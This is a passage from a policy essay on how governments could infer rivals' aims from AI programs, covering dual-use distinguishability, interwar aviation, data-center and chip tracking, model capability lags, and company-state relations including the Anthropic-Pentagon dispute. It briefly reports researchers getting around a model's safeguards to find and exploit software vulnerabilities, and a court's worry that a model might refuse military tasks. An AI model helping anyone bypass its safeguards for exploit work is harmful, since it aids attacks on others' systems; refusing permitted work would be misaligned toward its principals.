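Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system has a military purpose will probably be in its code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. Governments will be reluctant to grant that access because the same techniques will also be used in weapons, logistics and commercial products.

This forecast goes beyond the cases used to test the theory. AI is not one of the 24 technologies, because the data set leaves out components, means of production and anything that only improves other weapons. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe briefly rate some of these exclusions, including semiconductors, high-performance computers and electricity, which they judge hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No states have seriously considered limiting these three as arms, but Vaynman and Volpe don't count this as support for the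 theory, because states would have gained little from mutual restraint. If states fear advanced AI much more than they feared electricity, they will have more reason to accept inspections, and their past indifference to limits on electricity is a poor guide to what they will do about AI.

In their chapter for the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe add that AI could make it harder to tell whether other technologies are civilian or military. They expect militaries to convert civilian systems faster, perhaps in hours when that only requires retraining a model. AI may also remove features that used to identify weapons. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, and a cargo vessel that steers itself could carry missile launchers and still look like any other freighter. The estimate of hours probably applies only to software. A crop-monitoring drone, for example,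 cannot attack anything until someone supplies and fits explosives and a way to release them.

### Which stages give most away

The difficulty varies across an AI program. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) was an early attempt to apply the theory to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how governments classify such models. The paper divides development into inputs, capabilities, uses and deployment.

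The inputs to an AI program reveal little about whether it is civilian or military. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low, that of data as low and that of compute as low to medium. Compute rates highest because a large training run uses a lot of power and gives off heat, and because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. These clues may reveal that someone is training a large model, but not why. The internet text that developers gather for the first round of training suggests no particular use. Data can be more revealing during fine-tuning, the cheaper training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Satellite images of missile launchers, for example, suggest a military customer. But fine-tuning costs so little that a developer can wait until after an inspection to do it.

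As models improve, their capabilities become harder to classify as civilian or military. A model that plans well over long periods is useful to both military planners and retailers. Neither its developer nor an outsider can fully predict what it will be able to do in a specialized field, so testers have to find out by experiment. Companies often test civilian models in public, but armed forces usually test theirs in secret.

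An observer learns most from the hardware a model is used in. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable and software as moderately so. Aegis, an American missile defense system, for example, can stop short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to place Aegis in the Black Sea in 2009 because the system would have done little against Russian missiles and was plainly meant for Iranian ones. A more general model might learn to track several kinds of missile, which would make it harder to show that the system had such a limited purpose, but the interceptors would still have a limited range.

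For the deployment stage, Hickey proposes a conversion rate. If a rise of *x* percent in civilian capability raises military capability by *y* percent, the rate is *y*/*x*, and a rate close to 1 means that any civilian advance is also a military one. In 2024 Hickey judged the rate to be low because the models were too unreliable for most military work. Hickey also found some reassurance in American companies making all the frontier models, but this is out of date because the best Chinese models are now only months behind. Armed forces also do not necessarily use separate models. Anthropic sells its model Claude to businesses and the public. In November 2024 it announced that it had also deployed Claude in a top-secret environment so that American nuclear weapons officials could evaluate risks, as Vaynman and Volpe note in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

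Hickey points out that the inputs are the hardest part to read but also the least threatening militarily. That is true if the danger lies in particular weapons, because an observer can wait until a model appears in a missile or a command post, where its purpose is clearer. But a government that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance is most alarmed by the general model itself, at one of the stages that reveal least about a rival's intentions. If it waits until that model reaches a weapon, the warning may come too late.

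### Can policy restore the difference?

Vaynman and Volpe think AI need not stay in the dead zone. Their main evidence is that missiles and space launchers diverged because of decisions about where and how to deploy them. Governments could likewise require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on distinct hardware and isolated networks, or keep a record of its reasoning that people can check. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set such rules and supply military AI only to those who comply. Companies might join to avoid losing markets. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year.

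Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the proposal assumes that reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its rivals, that nobody could keep an advantage secret for long, and that the rules would not force companies to reveal information that weakens them. A government racing because it believes in a decisive first-mover advantage rejects the first assumption, so the cartel is least likely to attract the states whose aims most need clarifying.

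The analogy with silos also has a weakness. The superpowers buried their missiles to protect them from attack, not to help each other's analysts, and they would have lost that protection by leaving the missiles on the surface disguised as space launchers. A watermark gives its owner no such benefit. A government that wants to hide a military system can leave the mark off, so a missing mark proves little. If a state seeking dominance would run an unmarked system with probability 0.90 and a commercial state would do so with probability 1, the absence of a mark lowers the estimated probability that a state seeks dominance only from 0.30 to about 0.28. Inspectors could look for unmarked military systems, but they would need the access that the marks were supposed to make unnecessary.

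Differences between military and civilian AI are more likely to last when military users want them for their own reasons. As Hickey observes, equipment in the field needs durable, secure chips more than the fastest ones, and a drone cannot always wait for an answer from a distant data center. These needs favor small, specialized models that look different from commercial assistants. War planning, intelligence analysis and weapons research do not have these needs and can use the same large models that businesses use.

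### Airliners and bombers

Anyone who claims that AI is unprecedented has to account for civil aviation between the world wars. People suspected even earlier that civilian aircraft had a hidden military purpose. In December 1912, according to Airminded, a site on the history of aviation and war, the British attachés in Berlin suggested that the German government was subsidizing airship manufacturers so that their civilian craft would meet the minimum standard for military service. The attachés were trying to infer a state's intentions from a private industry's products, as analysts of AI do now.

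The Allies ran into the same problem when they tried to disarm Germany after 1918 under the Treaty of Versailles. Their inspectors had some 7,000 German factories to cover. The historian Richard Shuster, quoted in Vaynman and Volpe's appendix, writes that the inspectors had to separate general machinery from machinery specially intended for war material, and often could not, because many machines served both purposes. *Long Term Deception* recounts that private interests, including the Dutch aircraft manufacturer Anthony Fokker, at first helped the German government evade the limits on aviation.

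Fear of bombing then led to proposals for international control of aviation, according to a historian writing on the Cambridge Blog. The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932 became a main forum for them. One objection raised there was that a country without an air force could bomb its neighbors with converted airliners, so a ban on bombers would favor whoever had the largest airline. The most radical plans would have transferred both air forces and airlines to the League of Nations. In November 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned in a speech that "the bomber will always get through". *World police for world peace* (2009) describes how he also spoke favorably in that speech, though not very hopefully, of abolishing air forces and placing civil aviation under international control. A British draft treaty of March 1933 would have abolished military aircraft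 only if civil aviation could be effectively supervised. Germany left the conference that October, and the talks petered out in 1934.

Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless rate fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish for the whole period from 1903 to 2020, though the delegates at Geneva would have disagreed. The data set gives rockets, drones and spacecraft two entries each because they changed over time, and aircraft could reasonably have a separate entry for the years before the mid-1930s. Geneva would then look like another failure in or near the dead zone.

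The delegates may have been wrong about the aircraft, though. The German air force did use Junkers Ju 52 transports as bombers in Spain and Poland, but History News Network's *The shadow of the airliner* notes that it did not take them from civilian service. Disguise during development was a greater problem in practice than wartime conversion. In January 1936 Germany showed the Heinkel He 111 to the press as a fast airliner with ten seats, four of them in a smoking compartment where the bombs would go. It became one of Germany's main bombers. Bombers and airliners became less alike as air forces demanded heavier bomb loads and defensive guns, and airlines demanded comfort and low running costs. Missiles and space launchers later diverged in much the same way.

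AI therefore differs from earlier technologies more in degree than in kind. Interwar observers also had to interpret a state-backed commercial industry, and they too worried that it could quickly be converted to military use. The largest difference is that AI may need no conversion. An airliner with bomb racks cannot carry passengers on the same flight, and a mechanic at the airfield can see the racks. A data center can serve a retailer and a general staff at the same time, and its operators can shift capacity between them without any change visible from outside. Ordinary computers already posed this problem, and AI extends it to a technology that some leaders expect to decide the balance of power. Bombers and airliners became easier to tell apart because each needed things that the other did not. Whether the same happens with AI depends largely on whether armed forces come to need specialized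 models or find that the best general model serves them equally well.

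## What outsiders can see of an AI program

AI developers reveal much more about their work than armies did before 1914. They sell their models to customers in other countries, publish test results, report their spending to shareholders and build facilities that are visible in satellite images. This is a good reason to expect a rival's aims in AI to be easier to infer than its war aims were then, but whether they are depends on what each kind of evidence shows.

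### Money, buildings and chips

Capital spending is the easiest part of an AI program for outsiders to track, because companies listed in the United States must report it regularly and face penalties for misstating it. According to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings from the research organization Epoch AI, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together would soon spend more cash on capital investment than their operations brought in.

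Managers who spend on that scale expect something large from AI, but their accounts do not show what. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Advertising and video recommendations also run on AI chips, so companies that double their investment are not necessarily trying twice as hard to build AGI. Privately held developers have weaker obligations to publish accounts, though a few Chinese developers have begun to disclose more after listing on the stock market. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million.

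Data centers give outsiders a closer view of individual projects. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks them by the electrical power available to their computing hardware. In early November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site came first with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

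When Epoch's analysts know the number and type of chips at a site, they multiply the number by the power each chip needs. Otherwise they count cooling units and fans in satellite pictures and estimate how much heat the equipment could remove. The result should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, which for New Carlisle means roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. The order of the leading sites is therefore uncertain. If the errors are independent and log-normally distributed, there is only about a 60 percent chance that New Carlisle is larger than Colossus 2.

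The method can also produce errors that a margin of error does not cover. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Analysts can check an estimate against the site's power supply. American local governments usually post permits online, and an air quality permit for backup generators states how much power they can produce. But some large sites have much less backup power than they need at full load, and many other countries publish fewer permits. The database covers an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent, and most of its sites are in the United States.

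Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much inference goes into an estimate for a Chinese site. Analysts inferred that one building in Inner Mongolia was running from the cars in front of it and from colored streaks on the satellite image, which suggested that its cooling fans were turning. For a building still under construction, they multiplied its reported capacity of 100,000 AI chips by the share of racks reportedly in use in the area, about 76 percent. They put the whole site at 170 MW in August 2026, with computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

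Horinger has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but, on Epoch's figures, only 7 percent of its computing capacity, because its Huawei chips provide less computing per megawatt. Comparing the two sites by power alone would therefore overestimate the Chinese one. The usual estimation errors are too small to reverse the difference in computing capacity, so outsiders can be fairly confident that Colossus 2 has more, even though they cannot rank the top American sites.

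Outsiders can also use satellite images to correct companies' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares official claims with images of a data center in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and reports inconsistencies in both cases. It agrees with earlier skeptics that the images cannot show the chips inside, but argues that they are good enough to check construction and roughly estimate capacity.

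They help much less in showing who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another data center in Inner Mongolia, larger than Horinger, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The evidence that the data center trains large language models is a description by its operator.

Chip orders can give earlier warning than buildings, but reports of them often lack detail or confirmation. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* repeats a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. It doesn't give the number or model of the chips, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had not confirmed the plan. Limits on supply are firmer evidence. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the specialized memory that AI chips need, its output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent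 of Nvidia's.

An upper limit like this can rule out some plans for a few years, because a country cannot train more large models than its chips allow. It does not show which of the remaining plans the country has chosen. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

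### Models, papers and people

Anyone can try a released AI model to see how well it performs, which outsiders could not do with a German army corps in 1913. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes, allows the most thorough tests because outsiders can run it on their own machines. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, analysts took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. They treated the open model as level if it won in at least 5 percent of random resamples of the test results. If the open model's estimated score had to exceed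 the older model's, the lag was six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

These figures may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers can optimize for. They are also an imperfect measure of how far China trails the United States. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba offers some of its models only through its own service, and American companies publish some open-weight models.

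*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. Its testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. The testers also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They estimate the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

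The resulting lag of four to seven months is a range across kinds of test, not a statistical margin of error. If the 70 tasks are treated as a random sample, each model's success rate has a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points either way, although comparing models on the same tasks removes part of that error. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no defenders. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

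Other testers have reached similar results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Organizations using different tests agree to within a few months on what Z.ai's published models can do, which is an unusually good view of a rival's capability.

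Research papers can show how a developer built a model. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

For V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the figure Epoch AI also lists. The same paper's cost figure of $5.6 million misled many readers. The paper stated that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, but people repeated the figure without that caveat.

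A developer may also reveal something when it stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb. He was right, and he could be fairly sure because those physicists had little commercial reason to stop publishing. AI companies have an obvious commercial reason to withhold their research. When OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety. Outsiders would see the same lack of publications whether a company was protecting trade secrets or working secretly for an army.

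The safety reports that developers publish with their models are among the few public documents about abilities with military uses. They often describe how far a model can help someone hack a network or make a pathogen. But the developer usually chooses the tests, and the results show what the model could do for any user. A model that scores well at hacking may have come from a program to attack foreign networks, or it may have gained the skill because its developer wanted to sell a model that writes good code.

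Hiring is just as hard to interpret. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. OpenAI said it wanted his expertise in cybersecurity, but a foreign analyst could suspect secret work for American intelligence, and his background suited either purpose. Job advertisements can show that a company is expanding into chips or defense sales, but they cost almost nothing to post, and an employer recruiting for secret work can avoid them.

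Executives often state their aims outright, but usually to investors, recruits and regulators, whom they have reasons to impress. Remarks they did not expect outsiders to hear deserve more weight. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and compares its technical claims with papers and supply-chain data. Tech Buzz China considers the leak important partly because the remarks are so specific. But the details it examines concern Huawei's hardware, DeepSeek's compute and model training, so even this leak is mainly evidence of capability.

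### Whether ambiguity is the main danger

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her 2025 collection with colleagues that AI has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts, because meaningful progress takes place in datasets, private code and compute clusters. She thinks the most dangerous time is the murky period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. Because a longer period gives them more chances to misjudge, she argues that a quick and fairly open advance toward AGI could be safer than a slow and secret one.

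This contrast with missiles is too sharp. American intelligence estimates of the late 1950s projected that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, an estimate put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25. Missiles became countable only once there was a way to observe them. Something similar has begun to happen with data centers, whose true capacity Epoch AI described as opaque when it launched its database. Kreps herself later names compute tracking and energy use as ways to verify what a rival is doing.

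She also assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and competing companies can observe benchmark results, the scale of training or similar signs. Benchmark results are still available, but information about training has become scarcer. Epoch AI lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models from 2026, and marks its figure for GPT-5, from 2025, as speculative. An outsider can estimate the size of a company's largest data center building to within a factor of 1.4 without knowing how much of its capacity went into a particular model.

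Vaynman and Volpe are more optimistic about visibility in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They expect breakthroughs to remain fairly public because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. But they add that this visible commercial activity could hide military work.

Unreleased models weaken the first of those claims. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, so anyone who judged the company's capabilities by its products that winter was several months out of date. That delay was as long as the largest lag AISI now finds between open and closed models. Epoch AI warns that leading developers still do not always release their most capable systems, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives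 it no score on the index. Outsiders know about that system because Google announced it, and they would have trouble discovering one that its developer kept secret.

Breakthroughs may therefore become public eventually, but too late for a rival to respond. Unreleased models also make Vaynman and Volpe's worry about cover more plausible, since a company could supply a government with a model that ordinary customers never see. The company's public models would then be a misleading guide to what the government had.

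Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, objects to Kreps's remedy because rapid competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. The editors add that competitive pressure may also discourage the openness that is supposed to make speed safe. Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens its program while its rival stays secret, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

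Knowing a rival's capability can also increase the danger. In 1914 German leaders had a fairly clear idea of how much stronger the Russian army would be when its expansion program finished in 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, took this as a reason to fight sooner. An accurate count of a rival's chips could have a similar effect on a government that expected to lose a race to AGI and feared what the winner would do. Ambiguity about capability might restrain such a government. To be reassured, it would need evidence about the rival's intentions, and Kreps's indicators provide little of that.

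### Counting corps and guessing plans

Foreign attachés in Berlin before 1914 could count army corps, watch maneuvers and read the army bills that the Reichstag debated. But the plan for using those forces was secret, even from much of the German government. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently learned only on July 31, 1914 that the army meant to seize the Belgian city of Liège in the first days of a war.

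An observer can count a rival's forces and still misjudge its plan, as the French high command did before the First World War. It knew that Germany had reserve units but expected the German army to keep them out of the first battles. Without them, Germany seemed to have too few troops for a wide sweep through Belgium, so French commanders prepared for a narrower attack. In August 1914 the Germans put their reserve corps in the front line and made the wide sweep.

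An observer of an AI program is in much the same position. Megawatts, chips and dollars measure the program's scale, and test scores measure the capability of its models. To infer its purpose, the observer must also make assumptions about how its owners will use what they have. An analyst who assumes that chips now serving customers will go on serving them is making the same kind of guess as the French made about the reserves.

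In some ways, a rival's purpose was easier to infer before 1914. Germany had built railway sidings and platforms near the Belgian border that were much too long for local traffic, and British and French officers rightly suspected that the army meant to pass through Belgium. A general staff also had to write its plans down, so someone could sell them, as the Austro-Hungarian officer Alfred Redl did to Russia. An army needed an operational plan before it could mobilize, even if its government settled its war aims later. Germany drafted its best-known list of aims, the September Program, only after the fighting had started. By contrast, a government may support data centers for years before it decides what it wants from AGI, and until then there is no plan to steal. A company can also fill a data center with chips and decide later what to run on them.

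CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. That would improve the count of those inputs, but to learn a program's purpose, analysts would also need to know who uses which chips and what for. Epoch AI often cannot establish even who uses the chips in American data centers, because the companies that rent out the data centers keep the terms secret.

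## Whose intention it is when companies build the technology

Even if American analysts knew exactly who used every AI chip in China, and for what, they would still have to decide whether the users' plans were also Beijing's, because most of the users would be companies. Foreign attachés in Berlin before 1914 could usually skip this step, because the German state itself ordered its battleships. Their situation met the third condition that the older methods depend on, which is that the government controls the actions observers see.

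An AI company's actions and statements may not reflect what its government wants, for three reasons. The company may act without orders from its government. It may announce goals mainly to attract money. And its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, may do things nobody in the company intended.

A small extension of the likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the probability that the government decides whether an act takes place. A hostile government would then order the act with probability *h* and a benign one with probability *b*. If the company decides instead, it acts with probability *r*, whatever its government wants. The ratio becomes:

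likelihood ratio = [*ch* + (1 − *c*)*r*] / [*cb* + (1 − *c*)*r*]

With the earlier figures for a battleship, *h* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.05, the ratio is 19 under full government control. If *r* is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 2.6 when the government decides half the time, and to about 1.4 when it decides a fifth of the time. An observer who started with a probability of 0.30 that the rival was hostile would end at 0.89 under full control, 0.53 when the government decides half the time, and 0.38 when it decides a fifth of the time. An observer who assumes too much control will therefore judge the rival's government more hostile than the evidence supports, and one who assumes too little can miss a real warning.

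### A London laboratory as American power

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind was a London company that Google had bought two years earlier, and no army had asked it to build AlphaGo. Chinese military researchers still treated the result as evidence about the United States.

Xiao's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, measures the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo with a data set of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao uses the synthetic control method, which combines series that an event should not have affected into a comparison series, weighted to match the affected series before the event. Any difference that appears afterwards is treated as the event's effect. Xiao finds that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in publications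 on military AI by the People's Liberation Army, and calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China. In a separate reading of the texts, Xiao finds that Chinese military researchers used DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote Xiao's conclusion that these researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

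The statistical result shows that Chinese military researchers wrote more about AI after the match. The claim about whom they credited depends on Xiao's reading of the texts. That claim is also about capabilities, and a researcher can think Washington could use DeepMind's methods without believing it plans to. Researchers who want funding also have a reason to present a foreign breakthrough as a threat, so their articles may not reflect what Chinese leaders thought.

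The Chinese researchers were wrong about Google in 2016, but less wrong later. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees protested, and in June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. It then pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but withdrew that pledge in February 2025. Five months later the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An analyst who assumed throughout that Google's work was available to the American military would have been wrong for several years and then roughly right.

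In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that governments tend to see other states as more centralized and better coordinated than those states are. A government knows about the quarrels and accidents behind its own policies but sees only the results of other states' policies.

American writers make the same assumption about China. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of Chinese AI systems, says that the Chinese Communist Party erases the boundaries between state, military and private sector. It treats the systems as instruments of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. This closely resembles what Chinese researchers wrote about DeepMind, but the American claim may be more accurate, because Beijing has stronger formal powers over its companies than Washington had over a British laboratory.

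### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Patell and Guest study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Nearly all of their proposals concern the government, although companies are the ones trying to build such systems. They give three reasons for this focus: the government can buy strategic capabilities from independent companies, it may become more closely tied to them, and rivals may believe the ties are close even if they are not. They also note that private contractors already make many American weapons.

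Their paper is dated February 23, 2026. Four days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, one of the four companies with the $200 million awards. The dispute was over terms of use. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

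At a meeting on February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government could have compelled it to provide its services without restrictions. The court observed that these threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a risk. Officials kept negotiating a contract with the company afterward, telling it "we are very close here".

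Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. It had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

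A Chinese analyst could read these documents as evidence that the American government does not control the country's AI developers, since Anthropic publicly said no to the Pentagon and sued it. But the same record shows that Anthropic had little control over what the Pentagon did with Claude. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the military used the model. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns.

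That remark supports Patell and Guest's point about buying from companies, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If four developers each had an independent 50 percent chance of accepting its terms, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 94 percent. One company's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the American armed forces will be able to do, as long as other companies sell models that are nearly as good. A refusal would matter much more if it came from a company with a long lead over the others.

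The demand for "all lawful uses" is also weak evidence of what the Pentagon wants to do. A military planning to deploy fully autonomous weapons would make this demand, but so would one that had no such plan and objected to a supplier having a veto. Chinese analysts inclined to suspect a plan to deploy these weapons can cite the same document as Americans who believe the Pentagon only objects to the veto.

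### An order to switch a model off

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a developer much faster than it could make one cooperate. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a model: Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

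Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. It trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same period Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

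Beijing could not easily have told why Washington issued the order. Greenberg Traurig notes that even Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The order might have been a precaution against hackers, as Anthropic's account suggests. It might also have been meant to keep a powerful cyber weapon out of foreign hands, which would fit the ban on foreign nationals, or to punish the company after the February dispute. The quick reversal counts somewhat against the last two explanations, because a better filter would not have removed either motive.

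The order also brought the company and the government closer together. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing. These commitments support Patell and Guest's expectation of closer ties.

Over these months the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, and the Commerce Department was restricting Claude's export while testers in the same department worked with Anthropic on its safeguards. By August, according to the California court, the government was discussing the use of Mythos in a range of sensitive settings. These actions more likely came from several agencies pursuing different aims than from a single American intention toward the company. An observer who treats them as one plan has to find a purpose that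 fits all of them.

### What Beijing can make its companies do

Chinese law gives the government more formal power over developers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow government rules on content, and many services must pass a security assessment and register before launch. State investors also hold small stakes with unusual rights in some technology companies. In 2021, one such investor took 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

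Beijing also has informal means of pressure. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before it was due, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in public. In 2025 officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which many of them wanted, to help domestic suppliers grow. As in Washington, these were mostly ways to stop a company from doing something, so they are much weaker evidence that officials choose what a developer researches.

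The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organization that studies China, goes further and argues that if Chinese developers succeeded in building AGI, the party-state would govern the resulting models and shape how developers align, deploy and export them. Beijing could plausibly do this with a finished system, given its legal powers, but that does not mean a Chinese company now working on such a system is carrying out an order.

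Power that a government has not used is hard to include in an estimate of its control. *c* describes who makes decisions at present, but a government can raise it quickly in a crisis. Washington also has legal means to compel companies, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. A rival that plans for the worst will therefore conclude from the law that companies on the other side are available to their government whenever it needs them. That conclusion is a reasonable guide to capability but a misleading guide to present intentions, because nearly every government with such a law would look equally threatening.

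Rivals can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a government's control over AI that a company has built. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could effectively control and use an American company's AGI. They would then have less reason to fear an American government with AGI, but its promises would also reassure them less, because a president cannot credibly promise restraint on behalf of a company he does not control.

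### What companies gain from alarm

Several American developers say they aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. A rival government could take these statements as a plan, but Mueller warns that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate the military and coercive potential of AGI because exaggeration attracts investment. He advises a government that leads the race to avoid such exaggeration if its rival is insecure, but acknowledges that Washington has little say compared with the companies.

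A company that expected to build AGI soon would tell investors so, but a company that was unsure and needed money for data centers might tell them the same thing. If the probabilities of their saying so are 0.95 and 0.80, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which makes the statement weak evidence of what a company expects. A founder may also believe the forecast and still repeat it more often while raising money. The same difficulty applies to Chinese executives who talk about AGI. Foreign governments therefore have good reason to look at how a company spends the money it raises.

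Companies also tell their own governments what rivals intend. In a March 2025 policy submission to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek as subsidized and controlled by the Chinese state. DeepSeek was a competitor that had just released a model comparable to OpenAI's at a much lower price. OpenAI may have been right about the state's influence, but it would have benefited commercially from American restrictions on DeepSeek either way.

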